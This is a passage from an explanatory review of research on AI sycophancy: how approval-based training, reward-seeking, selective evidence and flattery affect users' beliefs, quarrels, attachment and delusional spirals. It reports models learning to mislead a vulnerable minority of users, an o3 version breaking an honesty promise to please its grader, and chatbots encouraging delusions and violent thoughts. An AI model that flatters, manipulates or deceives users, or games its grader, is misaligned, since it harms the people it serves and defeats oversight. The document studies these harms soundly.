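The risky-choice case comes closest to Ana's, because the model gained by changing what the user did next. But the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that giving every user who took the risk a good experience was unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but this became unstable and did not make the model significantly more harmful. A slow campaign to change a user's beliefs therefore remains a theoretical possibility.

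### Models that learn to please their grader

A more recent experiment tests whether training can teach a model to pursue approval itself, not just to repeat the habits that earned approval. This is hard to tell from behaviour alone, because as long as the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) rewards what developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts just like one that tries to do what the developers want.

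Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

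The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the model's behaviour came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

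These versions of o3 had no safety training, so they were not the model the public used. The tasks involved code and honesty, not conversation, and Højmark and colleagues note that the same model may behave differently in ordinary chat. Still, the result makes it more credible that a model scored on users' approval could flatter or manipulate them in ways that training never specifically rewarded, if it generally tries to satisfy whatever scores it.

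### Incentive and intention

Most of the evidence concerns incentives, which depend only on the training set-up, whereas intention requires something like planning. The booking assistant switched from lying to discouragement after the researchers changed which conversations counted in training. This could be a sign of intention, but training could also have selected the new tactic without the model planning anything.

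The model's written reasoning is hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues found that it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes justified deceiving the user in the same way. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply. The experiments with o3 are stronger evidence of something like intention, because changing o3's belief about the grader changed its behavior.

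The difference between a trained habit of agreeing and planning for approval matters to users mainly because a model that plans could devise a new tactic in a situation nobody had tested. A model with only the habit will tend to repeat what worked in training, so a developer who knows the training conditions has some idea of where to look for the problem.

### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and those users did so consistently. Real people press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for various reasons, and many never press them. The simulation also gave the model a description of each user's character, which a real assistant would have to infer from conversation or memory. Developers normally combine user approval with other signals, such as correctness and safety. These differences should all make manipulation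 harder to learn.

But the result does not require most users to behave like the simulated ones, since 2% was enough. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters on factual and coding questions. The GPT-4o update showed that OpenAI's other reward signals did not always limit the model's agreement with users. The UK AI Security Institute has separately reported that an AI agent in a test tried to persuade a real person to further its task.

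Deployed models already treat some users differently. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests without any profile, the 14 models gave unwarranted agreement to 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it. The people who most needed correction were therefore less likely to get it. This behavior is much milder than encouraging drug use in a vulnerable minority, and the tests do not show that training on approval caused it.

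The kind of harm that Williams and colleagues produced would be hard to find in a real assistant. Average scores would hardly change if the assistant misled only a few users in a hundred, so good results on public tests are weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A better check is to examine how the model replies in the kinds of conversation it was trained on, especially with the users most likely to reward bad advice. Usually, only the developer has the data to do that.

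## What does agreement alone do to a person's beliefs?

An assistant that only agrees can make people surer of what they already think without making them better informed. Chatbots instructed to agree have made people's political views slightly more extreme, and people who discussed a quarrel with them were less willing to apologise than people whose chatbot had disapproved. Ordinary assistants are also sycophantic, but their effects are less clear. In the broadest experiment so far, one brought people with opposite leanings closer together. These findings concern assistants like Ana's second one, which had no position of its own.

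### How a belief should respond to evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a rational person revises a belief. Expressed in odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true / chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

Suppose Ana thinks rent caps are as likely to reduce building as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. She then reads a finding that would turn up 60% of the time if caps reduced building and 40% of the time if they didn't. The ratio of those two chances is 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 1, and she is now 60% confident that caps reduce building.

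The right ratio depends on how the evidence reached her. If an assistant passes on only what supports the view she has just expressed, she would have received a supportive finding whether or not the view was true. The ratio is then 1, so the finding should not change her confidence in the view, and agreement misleads people who don't correct for the assistant's selection.

### A chatbot that picks the most agreeable fact

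Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The question has two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. The user starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

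1. The user voices an opinion, at random but in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
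4. The user applies Bayes' rule as if the reply were impartial.

Each sycophantic reply multiplies her odds in favour of whatever she last said by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), even though the chatbot has no aim of convincing her of anything and she learns nothing about vaccines. One such reply takes her from 50% to 60%, three in a row take her to 77%, six to 92% and twelve to 99.2%.

The surer the user is of a view, the more often she voices it and hears it confirmed, which makes her surer still. If the chatbot always agrees, the model's rules imply that about three times in four she ends up certain of the view she happened to voice first. Once one view has received three more confirming replies than the other, she ends up certain of it about 97% of the time.

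Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at any point became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Almost no users did with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. The other half became sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. The rate rose with sycophancy and was already significantly above the impartial level when one reply in ten was sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70% as an estimate of how many of leading models' replies are sycophantic. At the low end of that range, the rules of their model imply that roughly 30% of users would become sure of the false answer.

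Falsehoods alone don't explain the result. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every level.

### Why true facts and warnings only partly help

One remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing anything. It can still choose which of its two facts to mention, though. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false answer, so the chance that at least one of them does is

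1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%

When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot supports her 40% of the time and a selective one 64% of the time. Because 64% is more than half, a typical round with the selective chatbot strengthens her false belief. In the simulation, limiting the chatbot to true facts made these spirals less common but did not eliminate them. A calculation from the same rules suggests that roughly 15% of users would eventually become certain of the falsehood if the chatbot always selected true facts to suit them, compared with 50% if it could also invent facts.

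The other remedy is to warn the user. In the simulation, a warned user knows that some replies may be sycophantic but not how many, so she estimates the share as the conversation goes on. If nearly every reply is sycophantic, she notices that the chatbot's evidence follows her own opinions and stops relying on it. She is more vulnerable at moderate levels of sycophancy, because many replies are informative and she can't tell which ones to ignore. False certainty was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic, and it began to decline when the share reached about 60%.

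When both remedies were combined, selected truths misled warned users more often than invented claims did, probably because selection is harder to detect. But the remaining risk to warned users is small. They know exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies and are unsure only how often it flatters them, so their confidence is well calibrated. No more than about 1% of them could ever become 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. Few real people know their assistant that well, so the case of unwarned users is more instructive.

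The model also leaves out much that protects people. The simulated user never asks a friend, reads a newspaper or sees what happens to a neighbour who had the vaccine, and she treats every reply as fresh evidence. The percentages are therefore not estimates for real users, but the simulation does show that agreement alone can make a careful reasoner falsely certain.

### More confidence without more truth

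Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a related result with a less extreme chatbot. It replies with the sort of evidence one would expect to see if the user's stated view were true, rather than looking for the strongest support. They proved that such replies leave the average user's belief unchanged.

The same 60/40 evidence shows why. Suppose Ana is 60% sure of an idea. She voices it 60% of the time and its opposite 40% of the time, and the chatbot answers accordingly. The chance that she receives evidence for her idea is

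0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

and this raises her confidence to 69%. The rest of the time, she receives evidence against it and falls to 50%. Her average confidence afterwards is 0.52 × 69% + 0.48 × 50%, or 60%, the same as before. The chatbot's replies come from her own expectations, so they contain no information about the world.

However, the average belief can stay the same while individuals' beliefs change. Someone who keeps proposing the same idea keeps receiving examples that fit it and becomes steadily more confident in it. A large group of users would become more confident without being right more often.

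To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

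| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that obeyed the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A participant who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has no reason to reconsider, whereas seeing 2-8-14 rules the guess out. People who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those with the default chatbot. Most still failed, but they lost confidence in their wrong guesses, as they should have. The default chatbot was about as unhelpful as one instructed to confirm every guess.

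A fifth version was instructed to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent, and 11.8% of the participants who used it found the rule. The examples people saw made the difference, and warmth does not seem to have been the problem.

The experiment comes close to a worst case because the confirming chatbot was instructed to choose sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, so its examples could never expose a mistake. In a conversation about rents, even a very agreeable assistant will sometimes mention a fact that doesn't fit the user's view. The default chatbot may also have treated the game as a request to illustrate the participant's guess. The benefit was clear only for random examples, since the difference in discoveries between contradicting people and confirming their guesses (5.7 percentage points) could easily be due to chance.

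### Political attitudes

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on people's actual opinions, with 3,285 participants. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their view, told to challenge it, or given no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

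*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. These changes are small compared with the shifts of 10 points or more that models produce when they argue for a side, but they came from one brief conversation.

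The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used models from three companies and tested the effects of facts and validation separately. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to the disagreeing one. When neither supplied facts, the two groups did not differ. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but a one-sided choice of facts made the attitudes more extreme. This fits both formal models, in which the user's confidence grows because of the evidence the chatbot selects rather than its validation.

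Participants also failed to make the correction that Bayes' rule requires. They rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots strengthened participants' belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Agreement may change fewer minds than opposition does. Song et al. (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, found that 33% of people who talked to a reinforcing chatbot changed their opinion at least somewhat, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 59% for an opposing one. In a later conversation with another person, 49% of those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement, compared with 31% of those who had used the opposing one.

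### Who was right in a quarrel

An assistant can also approve of what people have done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*, measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's past or proposed actions. They used three collections of messages:

- 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39% of the answers that took a side, and the models did so "48% more" on average.
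- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The article's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. Stanford University (2026) says this figure covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. It is a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely". The original article's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, which is 0% on the Reddit posts, so a relative increase can't be calculated for them.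 On the advice requests, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans. A relative increase of 48% would have brought them only to about 58%.

The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected them. The 51% therefore measures how often models contradict one forum's verdict, which may sometimes be too harsh.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

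People who read an endorsing reply to an imagined dispute were more convinced that they were in the right than people who read a disapproving one, by 1.5 to 2 points on a 7-point scale. In their own disputes, the difference was 1 point (25%). Those who read an endorsing reply were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 0.5 points (10%) in their own. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsing one.

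People rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the effect on apologies. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply changed their judgements.

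The experiments had no neutral comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from disapproval. The researchers had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a later experiment with 1,099 people that compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for part of what Cheng and colleagues found. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who became surer may have been right.

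### Warning real users

The simulated user who knew about sycophancy discounted the chatbot's replies, but real people seem to lower their opinion of the chatbot without discounting what it tells them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

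The two stronger banners reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people less inclined to use it again. People's conviction that they were in the right fell by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and their willingness to repair the conflict hardly changed. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a modest drop in conviction of up to 0.2 standard deviations.

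Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that agreement may work partly by making people feel understood, which the banners did not reduce. They point to earlier research in which flattery influenced people who knew it was insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general while doubting that this one is flattering them.

### Decisions in which people moved closer together

The main evidence against the worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger, or which public policy to support. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning. They then randomly got no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

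The study measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If agreement entrenches people, the gap should grow. Of the 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chatbot, even though it mostly gave arguments for the side that people already favoured. Counting only changes that were at least marginally significant, the gap narrowed in ten of the thirty decisions and widened in only one. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not widen it.

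This is probably because slanted advice still contains information. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more objective facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others did, which suggests that they had learned how far to discount its agreement. If users discount it correctly, a slant does no harm on average, and only an unfamiliar amount of flattery misleads them. Chandra and colleagues' unwarned user, at the other extreme, never discounts anything.

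Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments comes from their different comparisons. Agreement looks harmful compared with a chatbot that challenges people or shows them unselected evidence, while ordinary assistants look harmless, or even helpful, compared with no advice on the subject. In these decisions, no advice meant no chatbot at all, and in the gun-control experiment it meant a chat about cats and dogs. Both findings can be true, because an assistant may leave people better informed than they would be on their own but worse informed than an impartial assistant would.

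The subject probably matters as well. Few people's self-respect depends on a stock-market forecast, so most can accept a correction easily. A person who has just fallen out with a sister has more reason to hold on to a flattering answer, and less chance of finding out later that it was wrong. Each decision involved only one conversation, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone returns to the same subject for weeks.

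### The effect on human company

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports the longest experiment on sycophancy, which followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants given an assistant had up to twelve conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with a sycophantic assistant spent just as much time with others as people with a neutral one, but afterward they rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions lower, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale.

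The difference seems to arise because users compare people with the assistant. Users of the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI. For users of the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them, and felt less need to discuss the matter further.

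Satisfaction fell by only 0.19 points and was one of the study's exploratory measures. The sycophantic assistant also left people no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, which is evidence against the idea that agreement always builds confidence. But the assistants had no memory of earlier conversations, and one that remembered them might make people feel even better understood. If people talk less to their friends about their problems, they also hear less of the disagreement that might correct a flattering answer.

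### How much agreement people want

In the same work, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

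This preference has limits. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic than usual, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less inclined to use it again. People may want a certain amount of approval, perhaps more for personal troubles than for investments, and current assistants may already provide about that much. If so, competition for users gives developers a reason to keep their assistants agreeable, but not to make them more agreeable.

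### Delusional spirals

The most serious reports describe delusional spirals, in which someone comes to believe something outlandish over a long series of conversations. Chandra and colleagues recount the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Another man, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men continued to spiral even after they began to suspect the chatbot was flattering them.

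By late 2025, the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases, and journalists had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths. Such reports show that delusional spirals happen and what people and chatbots say to each other during them. But they can't be used to estimate how common spirals are, because many cases never reach a support group or a newspaper, and some of the more than a billion chatbot users would develop delusions in any year even without a chatbot.

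*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from 19 such users. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest.

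Each of the 19 people had reported harm or had relatives who reported it, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They did not compare these logs with those of users who remained well, so the 80% figure is not evidence that sycophancy was unusually common in these conversations. Chatbots might flatter people who never lose touch with reality just as much.

It is harder to tell whether the chatbots caused the delusions or merely featured in them. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time, and psychiatrists were describing patients who believed in an "influencing machine" as early as 1919. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied this question using the order of messages in logs from 19 people, collected in the same way. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely,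 an effect that fades over time. When they removed the effect of the chatbot's messages on the user's, the model predicted the conversations significantly less well.

Users influenced the chatbot strongly, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages. Once a delusional idea came up, the chatbot tended to keep it going.

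This is better evidence than a simple correlation, because causes come before their effects. But something outside the conversation could still have influenced both sides. A user who was becoming manic, for instance, might write something grandiose, see the chatbot echo it, and then write something even more grandiose. The echo would appear to have caused the escalation, even though it would have happened anyway. Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment could settle the matter, but that it would be unethical to risk making people delusional.

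The cases do resemble the simulated spirals in one important way. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, which is unrealistic for most people, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how this can become true of someone in a spiral. They may come to trust the chatbot over outside sources and regard mainstream knowledge as irrelevant, so friends and relatives who would have expressed doubt have little influence. The resemblance makes the explanation plausible, but the simulation leaves out mental illness, sleeplessness and drugs, any of which could matter more than agreement in a particular case.

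Where the researchers could identify the model, most logs came from GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a test called SpiralBench, in which one model plays a vulnerable or credulous user for 20 turns and another grades the replies. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, escalated less and pushed back more. If sycophancy causes spirals, they should have become rarer among users who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Checking this would require records of users' mental health from before and after the switch, which case reports can't provide.

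## Does agreeing with people make them easier to steer?

The evidence so far neither shows nor rules out that agreeing with people makes them easier to steer. In spoken conversations about feminism, GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone and shifted their opinions. The people it flattered did not shift measurably more than the few it didn't flatter, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

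The answer matters most for an assistant like Ana's third one, which agreed with her about rent caps and then turned her against the planning code. If agreeing with people makes them easier to persuade, sycophancy and persuasion make each other worse. Otherwise they are separate problems, and Ana's flattering assistant is no more dangerous than an equally persuasive one that never flattered her.

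Agreement could help a persuader in four ways:

- It could build trust, so that people check the system's claims less carefully.
- It could draw out personal information, which helps the system choose its arguments.
- It could lower the urge to argue back, because people defend themselves less against someone who seems to be on their side.
- It could bring people back, which gives the system more chances to persuade them.

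There is fairly good evidence that agreeable assistants win some trust and repeat visits. There is much less evidence that people who trust an assistant, or keep returning to it, are easier to persuade.

### Trust and the urge to argue back

After a single conversation, people trust a sycophantic chatbot slightly more than a disapproving one, but trust doesn't always lead to persuasion. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which talking to a neutral chatbot increased people's trust without changing their attitudes. The result also suggests that an assistant can earn trust without flattery.

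Before an assistant tries to turn Ana against the planning code, it can agree with her about something else. It can also praise her reasoning and soften its objections when it disagrees. Either approach might make her less inclined to argue.

Some evidence suggests that agreeing with people makes them easier to steer. In a 2025 study cited by Frantzi and colleagues, Anthony Wise, Xinyi Zhou and colleagues found that a chatbot with its own opinions was more persuasive when it shared people's values, and that its arguments sometimes backfired when their values clashed. But sharing someone's values is different from flattering them, and a chatbot that shares them may choose arguments that suit that person better. If clashing values drive people away, part of the difference also comes from the harm done by conflict rather than any benefit of agreement.

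Frantzi and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from an experiment by Haein Yeo and colleagues, who found that people were more vulnerable to deceptive rhetoric when it contradicted their beliefs. People who disagree with a message have more room to move toward it, which may outweigh any extra resistance they put up.

Sounding like a member of someone's party does not seem to make an AI much more persuasive. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025) reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4 wrote messages on divisive American political issues, sometimes imitating the language and beliefs of a political party. Overall, these messages were no more persuasive than the ones GPT-4 wrote without playing a role. GPT-4's messages still rivalled those of human experts and were more persuasive on some issues.

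This result counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a system can steer people just by sounding like one of them. It is weaker evidence about assistants, because a written message in a party's style does not respond to anything the reader has said. The average could also hide opposite effects if the imitation attracted some readers and put others off. Still, *Levers* found that appeals to listeners' moral values did no better in conversations.

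### What people reveal and why they return

The best evidence on personal information and repeat visits comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its users. "Steering" in the title means adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity, which let the researchers set the same model anywhere from cold and formal to warm and personal.

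Researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings. For four weeks, participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about emotional and personal matters or about British policy debates. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions a month later.

The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the user. A warm friend can still tell someone they are wrong, so the experiment shows the effect of a bond with a chatbot. It applies to sycophancy only if agreement creates a similar bond.

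Warmth had little effect on how comfortable participants felt sharing personal information. Their comfort averaged 68 out of 100 across all the settings, and the warm versions raised it by only 2.5 points compared with the cold ones. The subject of the conversations mattered more. After the first week, people who discussed personal matters were 4 points more comfortable with sharing than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 9 points.

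A system doesn't seem to need much charm to collect personal details. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes a large gap between how well users understand the privacy risks and how much they share. In it, the cybersecurity researcher William Seymour suggests that people may not suspect an ulterior motive because chatbots are still so new.

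AI systems may also be good at hiding such a motive. Gausen, who works at the AI Security Institute, reports that they beat humans at deception. That result doesn't show whether agreeing with people helps to draw information out of them. It is also unclear how useful the information would be to a persuader, since a short file of personal details added less than half a percentage point to the persuasive effect in *Levers*.

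Warmth had a clearer effect on people's wish to return. At first, participants found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people with a warm chatbot reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points, and this difference grew over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Among people who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on that inclination a month later.

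So people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern individually. They estimate that one more person would develop it for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

Gausen likens these results to addiction. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious, partly because attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. A month with a warm chatbot also made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. But the researchers calculate that the median model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

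Attachment would matter for manipulation if it made people act on what the chatbot told them. The closest measure of this was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6.

One belief did change after a month. People with a warm chatbot were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious or have feelings. A single conversation had no such effect, which is evidence that repeated conversations can change a belief when one does not. But the warm versions had spent the month talking as if they had feelings, so the change may have come from what they said rather than from users' attachment to them. The result also can't show whether attached users would adopt the chatbot's views on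 an unrelated subject, such as housing.

### Flattery and argument in the same conversation

Frantzi and colleagues studied flattery and persuasion together. Their 616 British participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (it had "not gone far enough") to 10 (it had "gone too far"). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and gave a second rating. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

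GPT-4o was randomly assigned either one of the two positions to support or no stance. When it was assigned a stance, it was told to keep to it "if tenable", but not to persuade anyone. This is closer to everyday use than most persuasion experiments, in which the model is told to persuade.

| GPT-4o's assigned stance | People | Shift compared with the control group, on the 0 to 10 scale | Conversations labelled sycophantic |
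|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 151 | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| None | 164 | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 137 | +0.38 | 86.9% |

Both assigned stances moved people in the intended direction. The feminist stance moved them the equivalent of about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the other stance moved them about 4.

Opinions also drifted nearly 4 points towards the view that feminism has not gone far enough when GPT-4o had no assigned stance. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to a leaning the model acquired in training, but acknowledge that good arguments for the opposite view may be scarcer and that people may have felt some pressure to give a socially approved answer. Whatever the reason, an assistant can shift people's opinions in a consistent direction without anyone telling it to.

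The researchers' estimates imply that a critic of feminism who started at 8 moved about 0.7 points towards the feminist side, while a supporter who started at 2 hardly moved, though this difference was less certain under an alternative analysis. Mirroring alone would have made critics more critical and supporters more supportive. GPT-4o drew critics towards its own leaning, even though it was at its most sycophantic in these conversations.

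A model, like a person, can be agreeable in manner while disagreeing in substance. Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if it showed at least two signs of putting rapport ahead of honest challenge, such as praising the person five or more times or dropping an objection when the person resisted. A model can do all of that and still present evidence for the other side.

GPT-4o argued differently for the two positions. When it supported the feminist one, it introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations and usually addressed people's reasons, even if they disagreed. When it supported the opposite position, it hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%. In those conversations, it addressed the reasons of 92% of the people who agreed with it, but only 25% of those who disagreed.

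Participants still rated the conversations about equally persuasive. Their ratings did not reflect how much a conversation changed their views or how well the model had argued, which supports premise 4, that people cannot reliably notice or resist manipulation.

On scales from 0 to 10, people in sycophantic conversations rated the AI's arguments as a better fit with their own beliefs (by 2.7 points), felt more positive afterwards (1.9 points) and found the conversation more persuasive (1.7 points). The link between sycophancy and feeling agreed with was strongest when GPT-4o had a stance to defend, so flattery may have helped to hide disagreement.

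Sycophancy had no measurable association with how people's opinions changed. The estimated difference in opinion change between sycophantic and other conversations was −0.05 points. Taken at face value, this means that the arguments changed people's opinions and flattery only made the conversation pleasant.

### Why the comparison could have missed an effect

The weakness of that finding is that almost every conversation was sycophantic. Of the 452 conversations with GPT-4o, only about 40 were not, so the comparison depends heavily on a small group. The uncertainty in a difference between two groups is roughly

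standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and s is how much individual changes typically vary. In this experiment, s was about 1.5 points. With groups of 412 and 40, the standard error comes to 0.25, which matches the reported figure. Two groups of 226 would have reduced it to 0.14. For this question, the 452 conversations were worth only about as much as 146 evenly divided ones.

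A standard error of 0.25 gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +0.4 points. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had gone too far, its total effect was 0.38 points. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of sycophancy that large.

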